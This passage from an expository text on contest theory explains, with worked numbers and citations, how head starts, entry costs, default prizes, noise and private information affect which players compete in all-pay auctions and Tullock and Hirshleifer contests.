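| Firm 2 | 40 | 24.0 | 40% | 24% |
| Firm 3 | 0 | 5.1 | 0% | 5% |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 100% | 100% |

The firms still spend 80 between them on average, because somebody always wins the prize of 100 and their average gains still add up to 20. But firm 2 spends much less than before and firm 1 spends more. Firm 3 also takes part far more often than firm 2, even though firm 2 has the longer reach. An observer who counted which firms spent money in a few of these contests might well conclude that firms 1 and 3 were the main rivals.

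When costs cross, there can also be more than one possible third active firm. Siegel adds a fourth firm whose costs are slightly lower than firm 3's at low scores and the same at high ones. The contest then has at least two equilibria, one in which firms 1, 2 and 3 are active and another in which firms 1, 2 and 4 are active.

Firm 3 can keep out a firm with lower costs because the newcomer has to beat one more active rival. Suppose firm 4 would pay 4.5 for 50 points, where firm 3 pays 5. A score of 50 beats both firms 1 and 2 5 percent of the time, which just covers firm 3's cost. Firm 4 would also have to beat firm 3, which it would do 85 percent of the time, so it would have a 4.25 percent chance of winning and lose 0.25 on average. Firm 4 therefore stays out at 50 points, and it stays out altogether if its advantage is similarly small at every other score. If firm 4 is already active,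 firm 3 stays out instead, because it has both higher costs and an extra rival to beat. The model does not determine which of these situations will arise.

Which players compete can also become uncertain if one player's effort changes what the prize is worth to another. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2021) gives the example of lobbyists who contribute to a candidate's campaign. The candidate can return the favour only after winning the election, so each contribution also makes the prize more valuable to the rival lobbyist. If the players' costs are ranked, there are still equilibria in which only two take part, but with more than two players the equilibrium need not be unique. Even with two players, the one with higher costs and a lower valuation sometimes gains more.

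### Head starts

A contestant with low costs at the beginning has a head start if its first points are free. Incumbent politicians have such a head start, as do long-serving workers in a contest for promotion.

A large enough head start eliminates competition. If firm 3 got its first 125 points for free, neither of the others could overtake it without spending more than the prize of 100. Firm 3 would win, and none of the firms would spend anything.

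A smaller head start leaves two players competing but changes which of them spends more. Suppose two players value a prize at 100 and pay 1 per point, and player 1 starts with 40 points. Player 2 never goes above 100 points, so player 1 could guarantee a win by buying 60 more, for a gain of 40. In equilibrium, each player spends nothing 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, each chooses a final score between 40 and 100 points, with every score equally likely. Player 2 has to buy 40 more points than player 1 to reach the same score, so player 2 spends more on average.

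Player 1 spends 18 on average and wins 58 percent of the time. Player 2, the weaker player, spends 42 on average, more than twice as much, and wins 42 percent of the time. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) proves that whenever players differ only in their head starts, those with larger head starts win more often but spend less. This reverses the pattern in a standard all-pay auction, where players with higher valuations spend more.

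Unequal head starts alone do not bring back a third player. If three players value a single prize equally and pay the same for each extra point, the third player, who has the smallest head start, must spend more than the second to reach any given score and therefore stays out.

With two prizes, all three players are active. Siegel finds that if player 2's head start is small, the contest divides into a "minor league" and a "major league". In the minor league, players 2 and 3 compete for one prize at low scores, because player 1's head start already puts it above them. In the major league, all three compete for both prizes at high scores. If player 2's head start is large, the minor league disappears, and player 3 either spends nothing or spends enough to overtake both rivals' head starts.

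### Entry costs and default winners

In the basic model, a player can take part by bidding a cent. In many real contests even a weak attempt is expensive, because a company must prepare a tender or a lobbyist must open an office. The outcome when nobody takes part also matters. A government may renew a contract with the existing supplier, and a policy stays in force unless somebody challenges it.

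Shelegia and Wilson (2022), in *Costly Participation and Default Allocations in All-Pay Contests*, combine the two features. Each player may stay out or pay a fixed cost A to enter, and those who enter also pay for their effort. If nobody enters, player i receives the prize with probability x_i, which they call the default allocation probability.

Suppose two players each value the prize at 100, entry costs 60, and a coin toss decides the winner if neither enters. If the rival stays out, staying out is worth 50 on average, while entering guarantees victory but leaves only 40 after the entry cost. If the rival enters, the best response is again to stay out, unless the rival is likely to lose to a modest effort. In equilibrium, neither player enters. This outcome depends on the coin toss, because if nobody received the prize when both stayed out, a player whose rival stayed out would enter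 and gain 40.

If entry costs only 20, each player enters 60 percent of the time, so nobody competes in 16 percent of contests. When one player stays out, the rival also stays out 40 percent of the time. The first player then wins half the coin tosses, for an average gain of 20. A player who enters with almost no effort wins 40 percent of the time, which brings an average of 40 before the entry cost and 20 after it. If both could commit to staying out, each would gain 50 on average. Shelegia and Wilson compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

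There can also be exactly one active player. If the second player values the prize at only 15, it would lose money by entering even if it were sure to win. The first player then pays the entry cost of 20, makes no further effort, and wins. For two players with any valuations, the paper sorts the possible outcomes with two numbers:

- A player's reach is v − A, the most effort it could afford on top of the entry cost if it were certain to win.
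- Its strength is v − A/(1 − x), which is lower because it also takes account of the chance of winning by default.

These formulas assume that each unit of effort costs 1. If the stronger player's strength is below zero, nobody enters. If it is above zero but the rival's reach is below zero, only the stronger player enters. Otherwise both enter at least some of the time.

Combining entry costs with default prizes also settles what happens when players are tied. Shelegia and Wilson prove that this leaves only one equilibrium for any number of equal players, and that all of them behave alike in it. Either they all enter with the same probability or none of them ever enters.

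Two of three equal players can no longer keep out the third if each has a one-in-three chance of the prize when nobody enters. Suppose the valuation is still 100 and the entry cost still 20. If only players 1 and 2 ever entered, each would gain 10 on average and neither would put in more than 70 of effort. Player 3 would gain only 3 on average by staying out, but almost 10 by entering and beating them both with an effort just above 70. In equilibrium, each of the three therefore enters about 45 percent of the time.

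A third player may enter even if it is slightly weaker than the other two. If the valuations were 100, 98 and 95 and only the two strongest entered, the paper's two-player formulas imply that they would again stop at 70. Player 3 could gain almost 5 by outdoing them but only about 2 by waiting, so it would enter. In the basic model, player 3 stays out because player 2 gains nothing. Here player 2 gains 8 because the chance of winning by default makes both leaders compete less hard, so a slightly weaker player can also gain by entering.

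The organizer of a contest can use default prizes to make the players compete harder. In the earlier example of two equal players with an entry cost of 20, each puts in 18 of effort on average, counting zero when it stays out, if both have an even chance of winning by default. If the organizer instead announces that player 2 will receive the prize 90 percent of the time when nobody enters, player 1 has little chance of winning by staying out, so it enters about 98 percent of the time. Player 2 can then seldom win by default, so it enters 78 percent of the time instead of 60. Each now puts in about 30 on average. Shelegia and Wilson find that an organizer who wants the most effort from two equal players should always favour one of them as far as possible in this way.

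## When weaker players drop out of a Tullock contest

In every contest so far, the highest score won for certain. In a Tullock contest, the player with the largest effort has the best chance of winning but can still lose. A third player that is not too weak can be active even without a tie, a second prize or unusual costs. In the lottery contest, each player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. A short calculation for this contest gives the participation threshold, the valuation below which a player does best to spend nothing.

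With valuations of 10, 8 and 5 again, players 1 and 2 would together spend 4.44 without player 3. If they still spend that much and player 3 spends 0.1, player 3 wins 2.2 percent of the time. It values the prize at 5, so it gets back 0.11 on average, slightly more than it spends. If it spent 1, it would get back only 0.92 and lose money.

Small bids gave player 3 the worst return per dollar in the all-pay auction, but in a lottery contest small efforts give the best return. A single ticket can be drawn however many the others hold, and each further ticket a player buys adds less to its chance of winning, because it also makes the player's earlier tickets less likely to be drawn.

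### Deriving the threshold

Let X be the total effort of all the players and x_i the effort of player i, who wins with probability x_i/X. As in the two-player case, an active player stops at the point where extra effort is worth exactly what it costs. The rivals put in X − x_i between them, so the condition is

v_i × (X − x_i)/X² = 1.

Multiplying both sides by X/v_i and rearranging gives the player's chance of winning:

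x_i/X = 1 − X/v_i.

The right-hand side is positive only if v_i is greater than X. A player whose valuation is X or less does best to spend nothing, so the participation threshold equals total effort.

Total effort follows from the fact that the chances of winning must add up to 1. If k players are active, adding up their chances gives k − X × (sum of 1/v) = 1, and therefore

X = (k − 1) / (sum of 1/v over the active players).

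Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved this contest for any number of players who differ in how much they value the prize or how good they are at competing for it. Hillman and Riley had a similar result in the 1989 paper that contains the two-bidder theorem.

The formula for X requires knowing who is active, and who is active depends on X. The way out is to add players one at a time from the top. With valuations of 10, 8 and 5, it works like this:

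- Players 1 and 2 alone would put in 1/(1/10 + 1/8) = 4.44.
- Player 3's valuation of 5 is above 4.44, so player 3 joins. Total effort becomes 2/(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/5) = 4.71.
- A fourth player would join only if its valuation were above 4.71.

The procedure stops at the first player who fails the test. All weaker players face the same total, so they fail too.

At least two players are always active. As in the all-pay auction, a lone active player could cut its effort and still win, and if nobody were active, a tiny effort would take the prize. The formula gives the same result. When only the top two players compete, total effort is v1v2/(v1 + v2), which is always below v2, so the second player also competes. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), which models Bitcoin miners with limited capacity, likewise finds that the active miners are the most efficient and that there are never fewer than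 two.

*Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which four players compete for the same prize, with costs per unit of effort of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. All four are active. If the fourth player's cost were 4.5, it would stay out, because the first three players' efforts make competing unprofitable for anyone with a cost of 4.25 or more. Each player who joins raises total effort and makes it harder for the next one to join, so the limit against the first two alone would be higher, at 5.

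### How strong the third player must be

For a third player, the participation threshold is

v1v2 / (v1 + v2).

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) states the same condition using a ratio for each player: the player's cost per unit of effort divided by the value of the prize. The weakest of three players stays out if its ratio is larger than the other two combined.

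If players 1 and 2 both have a valuation of 8, player 3 needs a valuation above 4, half of theirs, to compete. If player 1's valuation is 10, the threshold is 4.44, and if it is 100, the threshold is 7.41. A player with a valuation of 7 would therefore compete against rivals at 10 and 8 but not against rivals at 100 and 8. As player 1's valuation rises, the threshold approaches player 2's valuation of 8, so a lottery contest with a dominant leader comes close to the two-bidder result.

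A rival can also raise the threshold on purpose. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator that enters several subordinates in the same contest and decides how much each receives for winning. Suppose a company has two teams competing for a contract worth 100, with costs per unit of effort of 1 and 4. If the winning team receives the full 100, dividing by cost gives the teams valuations of 100 and 25, and an outside competitor needs a valuation above 20 to take part. By their formula, the company does better to promise 75 to the efficient team and 150 to the inefficient one. The valuations become 75 and 37.5, and the outsider now needs more than 25. The company still pays out 100 on average, because the efficient team wins two times out of three.

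### The example as a lottery

The table gives the results for valuations of 10 and 8, first without a third player and then with one.

| | No third player | v3 = 5 | v3 = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's chance of winning | 56% | 53% | 43% |
| Player 2's chance of winning | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Player 3's chance of winning | none | 6% | 28% |
| Player 1's effort | 2.47 | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Player 2's effort | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.64 |
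| Player 3's effort | none | 0.28 | 1.59 |
| Total effort | 4.44 | 4.71 | 5.69 |

In the all-pay auction, player 3 never bids in either case, and total effort averages 7.2. In the lottery contest, small differences in strength have small effects. A third player with a valuation of 7.9 wins almost as often as player 2 and gains 0.62 on average, compared with player 2's 0.67.

When player 3 values the prize at 5, it competes but gains only 0.017 on average, about a third of one percent of that value.

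Player 3's arrival makes player 1 spend slightly more and player 2 slightly less. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (Matros 2006) proved that an additional player always raises total effort relative to the prize and lowers everybody else's chance of winning, but can raise or lower an individual rival's effort. Player i's effort is X − X²/v_i, which rises with total effort X as long as X is below half of v_i, which means the player wins more than half the time. Player 1 wins more than half the time with or without a weak third player, so it responds to the extra competition by spending more, while player 2 wins less than half the time and cuts back. When player 3's valuation is 7.9, player 1's chance of winning also falls below one half, and it spends less than it did with no third player.

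Barring the strongest player can raise the total in an all-pay auction, but Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that this does not carry over to the lottery. Suppose the valuations are 100, 8 and 7.9. In the all-pay auction, barring player 1 raises the average total from 4.32 to 7.85, because the other two are evenly matched. In the lottery contest it cuts the total from 7.65 to 3.97. (An organizer who weights the players' efforts to obtain the largest total will keep at least three of them active if there are that many, as Franke and colleagues prove.)

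With these valuations, the lottery also produces more effort than the all-pay auction, but with valuations of 10, 8 and 5 it produces less.

### Share functions

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, found a way to put the whole contest on one graph. They use each player's "share function", which gives the share of total effort the player would choose to contribute if the total, including its own effort, were X. The usual method, working out each player's best reply to every combination of its rivals' efforts, becomes messy with many unequal players. For the lottery contest, the share function is the formula derived above, 1 − X/v_i, or zero if that is negative.

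On a graph with total effort on the horizontal axis and shares on the vertical axis, each player's share function starts at 100 percent, falls in a straight line to zero at the player's own valuation, and stays at zero after that. Stronger players have flatter lines that reach the axis further to the right. Adding the heights of all the lines gives a combined line, which bends wherever a player drops out. The table lists some points on the combined line for valuations of 10, 8 and 5.

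| Total effort | Player 1's share | Player 2's share | Player 3's share | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 215% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 130% |
| 4.71 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 37.5% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The players' shares of the total must add up to 100 percent, so the equilibrium is where the combined line crosses 100 percent. Here it crosses at 4.71, just before player 3's line reaches the axis. If player 3's valuation were 4, its line would reach the axis while the combined line was still at 110 percent, and player 3 would drop out.

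The combined line starts above 100 percent and slopes downward until it reaches zero, so it crosses 100 percent only once. A lottery contest therefore has exactly one equilibrium in fixed efforts, even when some players value the prize equally. With valuations of 2, 1 and 1, the all-pay auction has infinitely many equilibria. In the lottery's single equilibrium, player 1 wins 60 percent of the time and players 2 and 3 each win 20 percent of the time.

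### How many strong rivals it takes

A player's line reaches the axis at its own valuation, and the player is active only if its rivals' shares at that point add up to less than 100 percent. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, turned this into a rule that needs no graph. A player takes part if the percentages by which its stronger rivals' costs are lower than its own add up to less than 100. In the example, relative to what the prize is worth to each player, effort costs player 1 50 percent less than player 3, and player 2 37.5 percent less. The sum is 87.5, so player 3 takes part. A player facing three rivals with costs 20 percent lower and five with costs 10 percent lower would stay out, because the sum is 110.

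No single rival can have costs 100 percent lower, so driving a player out always takes at least two stronger rivals. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives the example of one strong player facing any number of equally weak players, all of whom stay in. If the strong player has a valuation of 100 and fifty others have valuations of 10, the strong player wins 90 percent of the time and each of the others wins 0.2 percent of the time.

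This bears on Tullock's puzzle about low spending on lobbying. Suppose the prize is worth the same amount of money to every player, and the strong player is ten times as effective per dollar as the others. Total spending then stays below about 19 percent of the prize, however many weak players there are. A lottery contest can therefore have many lobbyists and low spending, but, as in the all-pay model, spending is low only if the contest is extremely unequal.

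If there are several equally strong players at the top, they can keep out everyone else. Cornes and Hartley prove that only the top type is active once its number reaches

a1/(a1 − a2),

where a1 is the ability of the top type, measured as effective effort per dollar, and a2 is the ability of the next type down. The proof follows from the formula for total effort. By themselves, n equal players with a valuation of v1 put in (n − 1)/n of v1, and the next type stays out if its valuation is no higher than that.

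With a 10 percent gap in ability, ten top players are just enough to exclude the rest. With only nine, a single weaker player would join and win about 1 percent of the time. Excluding weaker players takes two top players when the gap is 50 percent and a hundred when it is 1 percent. In an all-pay auction, two equally strong players exclude all weaker ones, however small the gap.

Even in a lottery contest, if players' costs are random, the fraction who take part approaches zero as the number of potential entrants grows. Arnosti and Weinberg credit this 1995 result to Mark Gradstein.

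Bitcoin mining is close to a literal lottery contest. Miners compete for a fixed reward by guessing solutions to a puzzle, so each miner's chance of being first is proportional to its computing power. According to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the lottery contest has become the standard model of this competition. Arnosti and Weinberg used it to explain why so few organizations do most of the mining. In one of their examples, the miners' costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so no miner's cost is more than twice the lowest. Only seven miners take part, however many others could join, and the two with the lowest costs do about 67 percent of the mining. In an all-pay auction with the same costs, one of those two would always win.

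When Arnosti and Weinberg wrote, four mining pools accounted for more than half of all blocks, the batches of transactions for which miners earn rewards. Pools combine equipment from many owners, but Arnosti and Weinberg also cite an estimate that eleven organizations controlled most of the world's mining power. This concentration fits the model, but it does not show that unequal costs were the cause. Large miners may also get more out of each machine, which Arnosti and Weinberg treat as a separate cause.

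### When nobody drops out

When r = 1, a player's effort shrinks gradually to zero as its valuation falls towards the threshold. When r is above 1, effort drops abruptly to zero. When r is below 1, there is no threshold, and every player is active no matter how weak it is.

When r = 1/2, a player's chance of winning is the square root of its effort divided by the sum of all players' square roots. If the rivals' square roots add up to 4, an effort of 0.01 wins about 2.4 percent of the time and an effort of 0.0001 about 0.25 percent. Cutting effort to a hundredth therefore cuts the chance of winning only to about a tenth. As effort shrinks, the chance of winning per unit of effort grows without limit, which economists describe by saying that the first unit of effort is infinitely productive. So for any player who values the prize, however little, some small enough effort is profitable.

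In the example with valuations of 10, 8 and 5, the players now win 40, 35 and 25 percent of the time. If player 3's valuation were only 1, far below the lottery's threshold of 4.44, it would still put in about 0.04 and win 8.6 percent of the time. On Cornes and Hartley's graph, the share functions become curves that approach the axis but never touch it. The combined curve still crosses 100 percent only once. Cornes and Hartley prove in the published version of their paper, *Asymmetric contests with general technologies* (2005), that there is a single equilibrium in fixed efforts whenever each player has diminishing returns.

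Cornes and Hartley do not believe that the first unit of effort is infinitely productive. They regard this assumption as a by-product of a convenient formula, and they point out that in a contest with many players, everyone's effort is so small that the least plausible part of the formula determines the result. They replace x^r with (x + k)^r − k^r, where k is a positive constant. Returns still diminish, but the first unit has only a limited effect, and weak players drop out again. If r is 1/2 and k is 1, a third player facing rivals with valuations of 10 and 8 needs a valuation above about 2.7 to compete. Diminishing returns lower this threshold, but they remove it only if the first unit is infinitely productive.

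A fixed cost of taking part can also keep weak players out. In the lottery contest with valuations of 10, 8 and 5, the player with a valuation of 5 gains 0.017, so an entry fee of 0.02 would keep it out. With r = 1/2, the player with a valuation of 1 gains about 0.047, so a fee of 0.05 would keep it out.

Cornes and Hartley study a contest in which equal players decide in turn whether to pay a fee and enter, each knowing what the earlier ones decided. In a lottery contest for a prize of 100, two entrants would gain 25 each before the fee, and three would gain 11.1 each. With any fee between those two amounts, exactly two players enter. If the fee is just under 25, they spend almost 100 between them, about half on fees and half on effort. An observer who saw only two contestants and heavy spending might mistake this for an all-pay auction, but the larger spender would not be certain to win,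 and the players who stayed out would be just as strong as those who entered.

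## How noise and private information change who competes

When the contest's decisiveness, r, is 1, a third player competes if it is strong enough. In the all-pay auction, where r is infinite, a third player weaker than the other two never competes. A modest rise in r above 1 is enough to cut the number of active players to two, but they need not be the strongest two.

### How often an active player must win

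When r is above 1, a small effort brings a disproportionately small chance of winning. At r = 1.5, if a player's effort is already small compared with its rivals' efforts, halving it cuts the player's chance of winning by about 65 percent. A player therefore has to compete for a substantial chance of winning or stay out.

To find the smallest worthwhile share, let p be a player's chance of winning and x its effort. Each extra unit of effort raises the chance by r × p(1 − p)/x. An active player stops where that increase is worth exactly what it costs, so

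x = r × v × p(1 − p).

The player wins v × p on average, so after paying x it gains

v × p × (1 − r(1 − p)).

This is negative unless p is at least 1 − 1/r. An active player must win at least 20 percent of the time when r is 1.25, a third of the time when r is 1.5, and half the time when r is 2.

Cornes and Hartley point out that no more than r/(r − 1) players can be active in an equilibrium with fixed efforts. Once r is above 1.5, the limit is two, even if a hundred equally strong players could compete. Above r = 2 there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts, because each active player would have to win more than half the time, and two players cannot both do that.

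Unequal players reach that point sooner. When only two compete, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so their efforts are proportional to their valuations. Player 2 then wins often enough only if

r ≤ 1 + (v2/v1)^r.

For valuations of 10 and 8, the highest r that satisfies this is about 1.69. The limit is 2 for equal players, 1.38 if one valuation is twice the other, and 1.07 for valuations of 100 and 8. When r is above the limit, player 2 would lose money on average by competing every time, so it has to stay out some of the time.

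### When the third player drops out

A third player has to consider its rivals' efforts after they have been raised to the power r. If B is the sum of those numbers, a player with valuation v does best to stay out when

B ≥ v^r × (r − 1)^(r − 1) / r^r.

The table applies this test to a third player facing two leaders. The leaders value the prize at 10 and 8, and they spend what they would if the third player were absent.

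| Decisiveness (r) | Valuation the third player needs to join | Most players who can be active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.44 | no limit |
| 1.05 | 5.46 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 6.21 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 7.42 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 7.93 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 9.88 | 3 |

The player with a valuation of 5, who spends a little in the lottery contest, drops out by r = 1.03. The required valuation reaches 8 at about r = 1.26, where the two leaders can keep out anyone weaker than player 2. At r = 1.5, they could keep out a third player stronger than player 2. In this example, the third player stays out even when the contest is far from an all-pay auction.

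However, when r is above 1, a player's best choice can depend on who else is competing, and the same contest can have several equilibria. Suppose three players each value the prize at 100 and r is 1.4. In one equilibrium, only two compete. Each spends 35, wins half the time and gains 15 on average. If the third matched them, it would win a third of the time and lose 1.67 on average, and any other positive effort would also lose money, so it stays out. In another equilibrium, all three compete, and each spends 31.1 and gains 2.2 on average.

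With equal players, it is easy to find the range in which both are possible. If the prize is worth 1, two active players spend r/4 each, and the third stays out if

2 × (r/4)^r ≥ (r − 1)^(r − 1) / r^r,

which is true from about r = 1.35 upward. Three active players each win a third of the time and spend 2r/9, which leaves them a gain of 1/3 − 2r/9. That is positive until r reaches 1.5. Between 1.35 and 1.5, therefore, either two or three of the players may compete. Total spending is much higher if all three do: 93 instead of 70 in the example.

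With more players, the number who are active is even less certain. By Cornes and Hartley's conditions, if twenty equal players compete at r = 1.1, any number from 5 to 11 of them may be active.

### Which two?

The two active players in the all-pay auction are always the strongest two, but in a Tullock contest with r above 1, the strongest player may stay out.

Take valuations of 10, 8 and 7.9, with r = 1.8. At most two players can be active in an equilibrium in fixed efforts. Players 1 and 2 are too unequal, because r exceeds their limit of 1.69, and so are players 1 and 3. The only such equilibrium is between players 2 and 3, who are almost equal and have a limit of 1.98. Their efforts are 3.60 and 3.55, and both make a small profit. Player 1 stays out, even though it values the prize most, because it would have to beat both of them. An effort of 4.4 would win 42 percent of the time, which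 is worth only 4.2, and no other positive effort would do better than break even.

The proof that player 3 never bids in an all-pay auction depended on a stronger player being able to beat player 3 for certain by copying player 3's highest bid. With noise, copying would no longer guarantee beating player 3. If player 1 copied player 3's effort of 3.55, it would face two rivals at about that level, while player 3 faces only one, so player 1 would win about a third of the time, compared with player 3's 49 percent.

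Cornes and Hartley show more generally that active players can be less efficient than inactive ones, but the gap cannot be too large. At r = 2, two equal players can keep out a third only if its valuation is no more than about 1.4 times theirs.

With many players, working out who competes can be a hard computing problem. The analysis by He and colleagues uses total output, which is the sum of all players' efforts, each raised to the power of that player's own r. A player must take part if the total is low and drop out if it is high. In between, the answer depends on whether the total already includes that player's contribution, so the only general method is to try different combinations of active players. When many players have an r between 1 and 2, He and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays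 fast as the problem grows. If every player's r is 1 or less, a simple search finds the single equilibrium.

### From r = 2 to the all-pay auction

At r = 2, the Tullock contest can already produce the same average spending as the all-pay auction. With valuations of 10 and 8, in one equilibrium player 1 always spends 4, while player 2 spends 4 in 80 percent of contests and nothing in the rest.

To check this, suppose player 2 spends x against player 1's 4. Its average gain is 8x²/(x² + 16) − x, which is zero when x is 4 and negative at every other positive effort. Player 1's average gain from spending x is 2 higher, because player 2 stays out 20 percent of the time, so player 1 also does best to spend 4. A third player with a valuation of 8 or less would lose money on average at any positive effort, because it would always face player 1's effort and usually player 2's as well.

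Player 1 therefore spends 4 on average, wins 60 percent of the time and has an average net gain of 2. Player 2 spends 3.2 on average, wins 40 percent of the time and has an average net gain of 0. These numbers all match those in the all-pay auction, although the efforts are no longer spread between 0 and 8.

*Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) proved that a wide class of noisy contests has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as the all-pay auction. In the Tullock contest, this result holds for every r of 2 or more, and average spending also matches the all-pay auction's (Kirkegaard, 2010, *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*). Alcalde and Dahm describe this as partial support for the all-pay auction, since it concerns one equilibrium and there may be others.

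With r still at 2, there is another equilibrium if player 3's valuation is 7.9. In it, player 2 always spends 3.95, and player 3 spends the same in almost 99 percent of contests and nothing in the rest. Player 1 then does best to stay out, so it gains nothing instead of 2. Total spending averages 7.85 instead of 7.2.

This cannot happen if r is high enough. Players 2 and 3 never spend more than 8, so at r = 25, player 1 could spend 9, win at least 91 percent of the time and profit on average. It would therefore not stay out. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives general conditions under which every equilibrium of a noisy contest has the same payoffs and total spending as the all-pay auction. Ewerhart's earlier paper, *Elastic contests and the robustness of the all-pay auctions*, covers contests in which a player who knows a rival's bid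 always does better either to outbid it or to abstain. In every equilibrium of such a contest, at most one player makes a profit.

Neither result shows how many players are active. Player 1 must be active, because it could not gain 2 without spending anything. But the payoffs and total spending could stay the same if player 2 won fewer contests, player 1 won slightly more, and player 3 won a few. So these results support the all-pay auction's predictions about profit and spending more firmly than its prediction that only two players bid.

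### When the gap in effort decides

In a Tullock contest, only the ratio between efforts matters, so a player who spends 2 against 1 has the same chance as one who spends 200 against 100. In a Hirshleifer contest, named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, the difference matters instead. A lead of 1 is worth as much at 101 against 100 as at 2 against 1. The chance of winning is

e^(hx) / (sum of e^(hx) over all players),

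where e is about 2.718 and h measures how decisive the contest is. A player who spends nothing still has some chance of winning, even against rivals who spend a lot.

If h is low, nobody spends anything. An extra unit of effort is worth v × h × p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter. With valuations of 10, 8 and 5 and an h below 0.4, the extra unit is worth less than the 1 spent on it, even to player 1, so all three players spend nothing and each wins a third of the time.

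At h = 0.5, player 1 spends 3.31 and wins 72 percent of the time. The other two players spend nothing, because no amount of spending would raise either one's expected payoff, and each still wins 14 percent of the time.

Ewerhart and Sun prove in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that at most one player is active when noise is high or intermediate. This is because extra effort raises a player's chance of winning most when that chance is one half. If a player whose chance is below one half gains from a little effort, it gains even more by adding to it, so only a player who wins at least half the time can settle on a fixed positive effort.

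When noise is low, at least some players must randomize, and there are many kinds of equilibrium. As the noise vanishes, at least two players spend amounts that range up to the second-highest valuation, and any others eventually drop out. Unlike the results on payoffs, this result concerns who is active, and in the limit it agrees with the all-pay auction. As noise falls toward that limit, however, the number of active players first rises, from none to one and only later to two or more, whereas making a Tullock contest more decisive removes competitors.

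### Two bidders who cannot see each other's valuations

Noise is one way in which real contests differ from the basic model. Another is that contestants rarely know exactly what the prize is worth to their rivals. (They may not even know how many rivals will turn up, a case modelled in *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions* (2017).)

Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, studied an all-pay auction between two bidders, each of whom knows its own valuation but only the probability distribution of its rival's. They proved that the auction has exactly one equilibrium, in which neither bidder randomizes and each bids more the higher its own valuation.

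Suppose each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A bidder with valuation v then bids v²/200. If its valuation is 60, it bids 18 and wins whenever the rival's valuation is lower, which happens 60 percent of the time. That chance of winning is worth 36, so the bidder gains 18 on average. If it bid 32, as though its valuation were 80, it would win 80 percent of the time but gain only 16 on average.

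With complete information, a bidder who knows it is the weaker one gains nothing on average. With private information, a bidder that is weaker on average sometimes has the higher valuation, and it profits when it does. In Amann and Leininger's main example, rescaled so that valuations lie between 0 and 100, player 1's average valuation is about 83 and player 2's is about 67. Player 2 bids nothing if its valuation is below 37.5, which happens 14 percent of the time. The low bids it could afford then would almost never win, because player 1's valuation is rarely low. By their formulas, player 2 bids 5.9 and wins 13 percent of the time when its valuation is 50, and bids 37.7 and wins 62 percent of the time when its valuation is 80.

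If both players knew that the valuations were exactly 83.3 and 66.7, player 2 would randomly choose to bid nothing 20 percent of the time. When valuations are private, whether player 2 stays out depends on its own valuation.

To a rival, a bidder with a private valuation can look much like one who randomizes. Player 1 cannot see player 2's valuation, so player 1 cannot predict player 2's bids, even though player 2 never randomizes. Amann and Leininger proved that as both valuations become almost certain to be close to 100, the bids approach the even spread from 0 to 100 that two equal bidders use under complete information. Randomizing in the basic model can therefore represent small private differences between bidders, an interpretation John Harsanyi proposed in 1973.

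The bidders also keep some profit. When each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the two bids add up to 33 on average. If valuations are concentrated near the top, with an average of 90, the bids total about 85 on average. The total approaches 100 only as the uncertainty about valuations disappears.

### What happens when one of them gets stronger

Under complete information, when one of two equal bidders becomes stronger, it spends no more than before and its rival spends less.

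Kirkegaard found the opposite when valuations are private, provided the players are nearly equal and their valuations can be as low as zero. Suppose each player's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Extending player 1's range to 120 raises player 1's average bid from 16.7 to 19.3 and player 2's from 16.7 to 17.0.

When player 2 values the prize highly, it must bid more to stay competitive because player 1's top bid has gone up. If the change from equality is small, these increases outweigh any cuts player 2 makes when its valuation is low.

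Giving one bidder a small advantage raises the total half as much as giving both bidders the same improvement. In this example, making player 1 stronger lowers the total only once player 1 is more than twelve times as strong as player 2.

The result holds however small the uncertainty is, as long as there is some. This is consistent with Amann and Leininger, because with very little uncertainty the level of spending is close to that in the complete-information model. Only the response of spending to a very small inequality differs. A slight difference between rivals is therefore a poor explanation for low spending on lobbying, since it may cause them to spend more.

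### When a third bidder takes its chance

When three equal bidders have private valuations, all three take part. If the valuations are equally likely to be anything up to 100, a bidder with a valuation of 80 bids about 34 and wins 64 percent of the time. Each bidder knows that it may have the highest valuation, and each makes a profit on average.

The outcome for unequal bidders depends on how weak the third one is. Suppose player 1's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, player 2's anything from 0 to 8, and player 3's anything from 0 to 5. There is an equilibrium in which all three bid, but player 3 bids very little unless its valuation is close to 5:

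| Player 3's valuation | Player 3's bid | Its chance of winning | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | almost 0 | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 3% | 0.01 |
| 4.5 | 0.79 | 19% | 0.05 |
| 4.8 | 2.35 | 52% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 4.71 | 100% | 0.29 |

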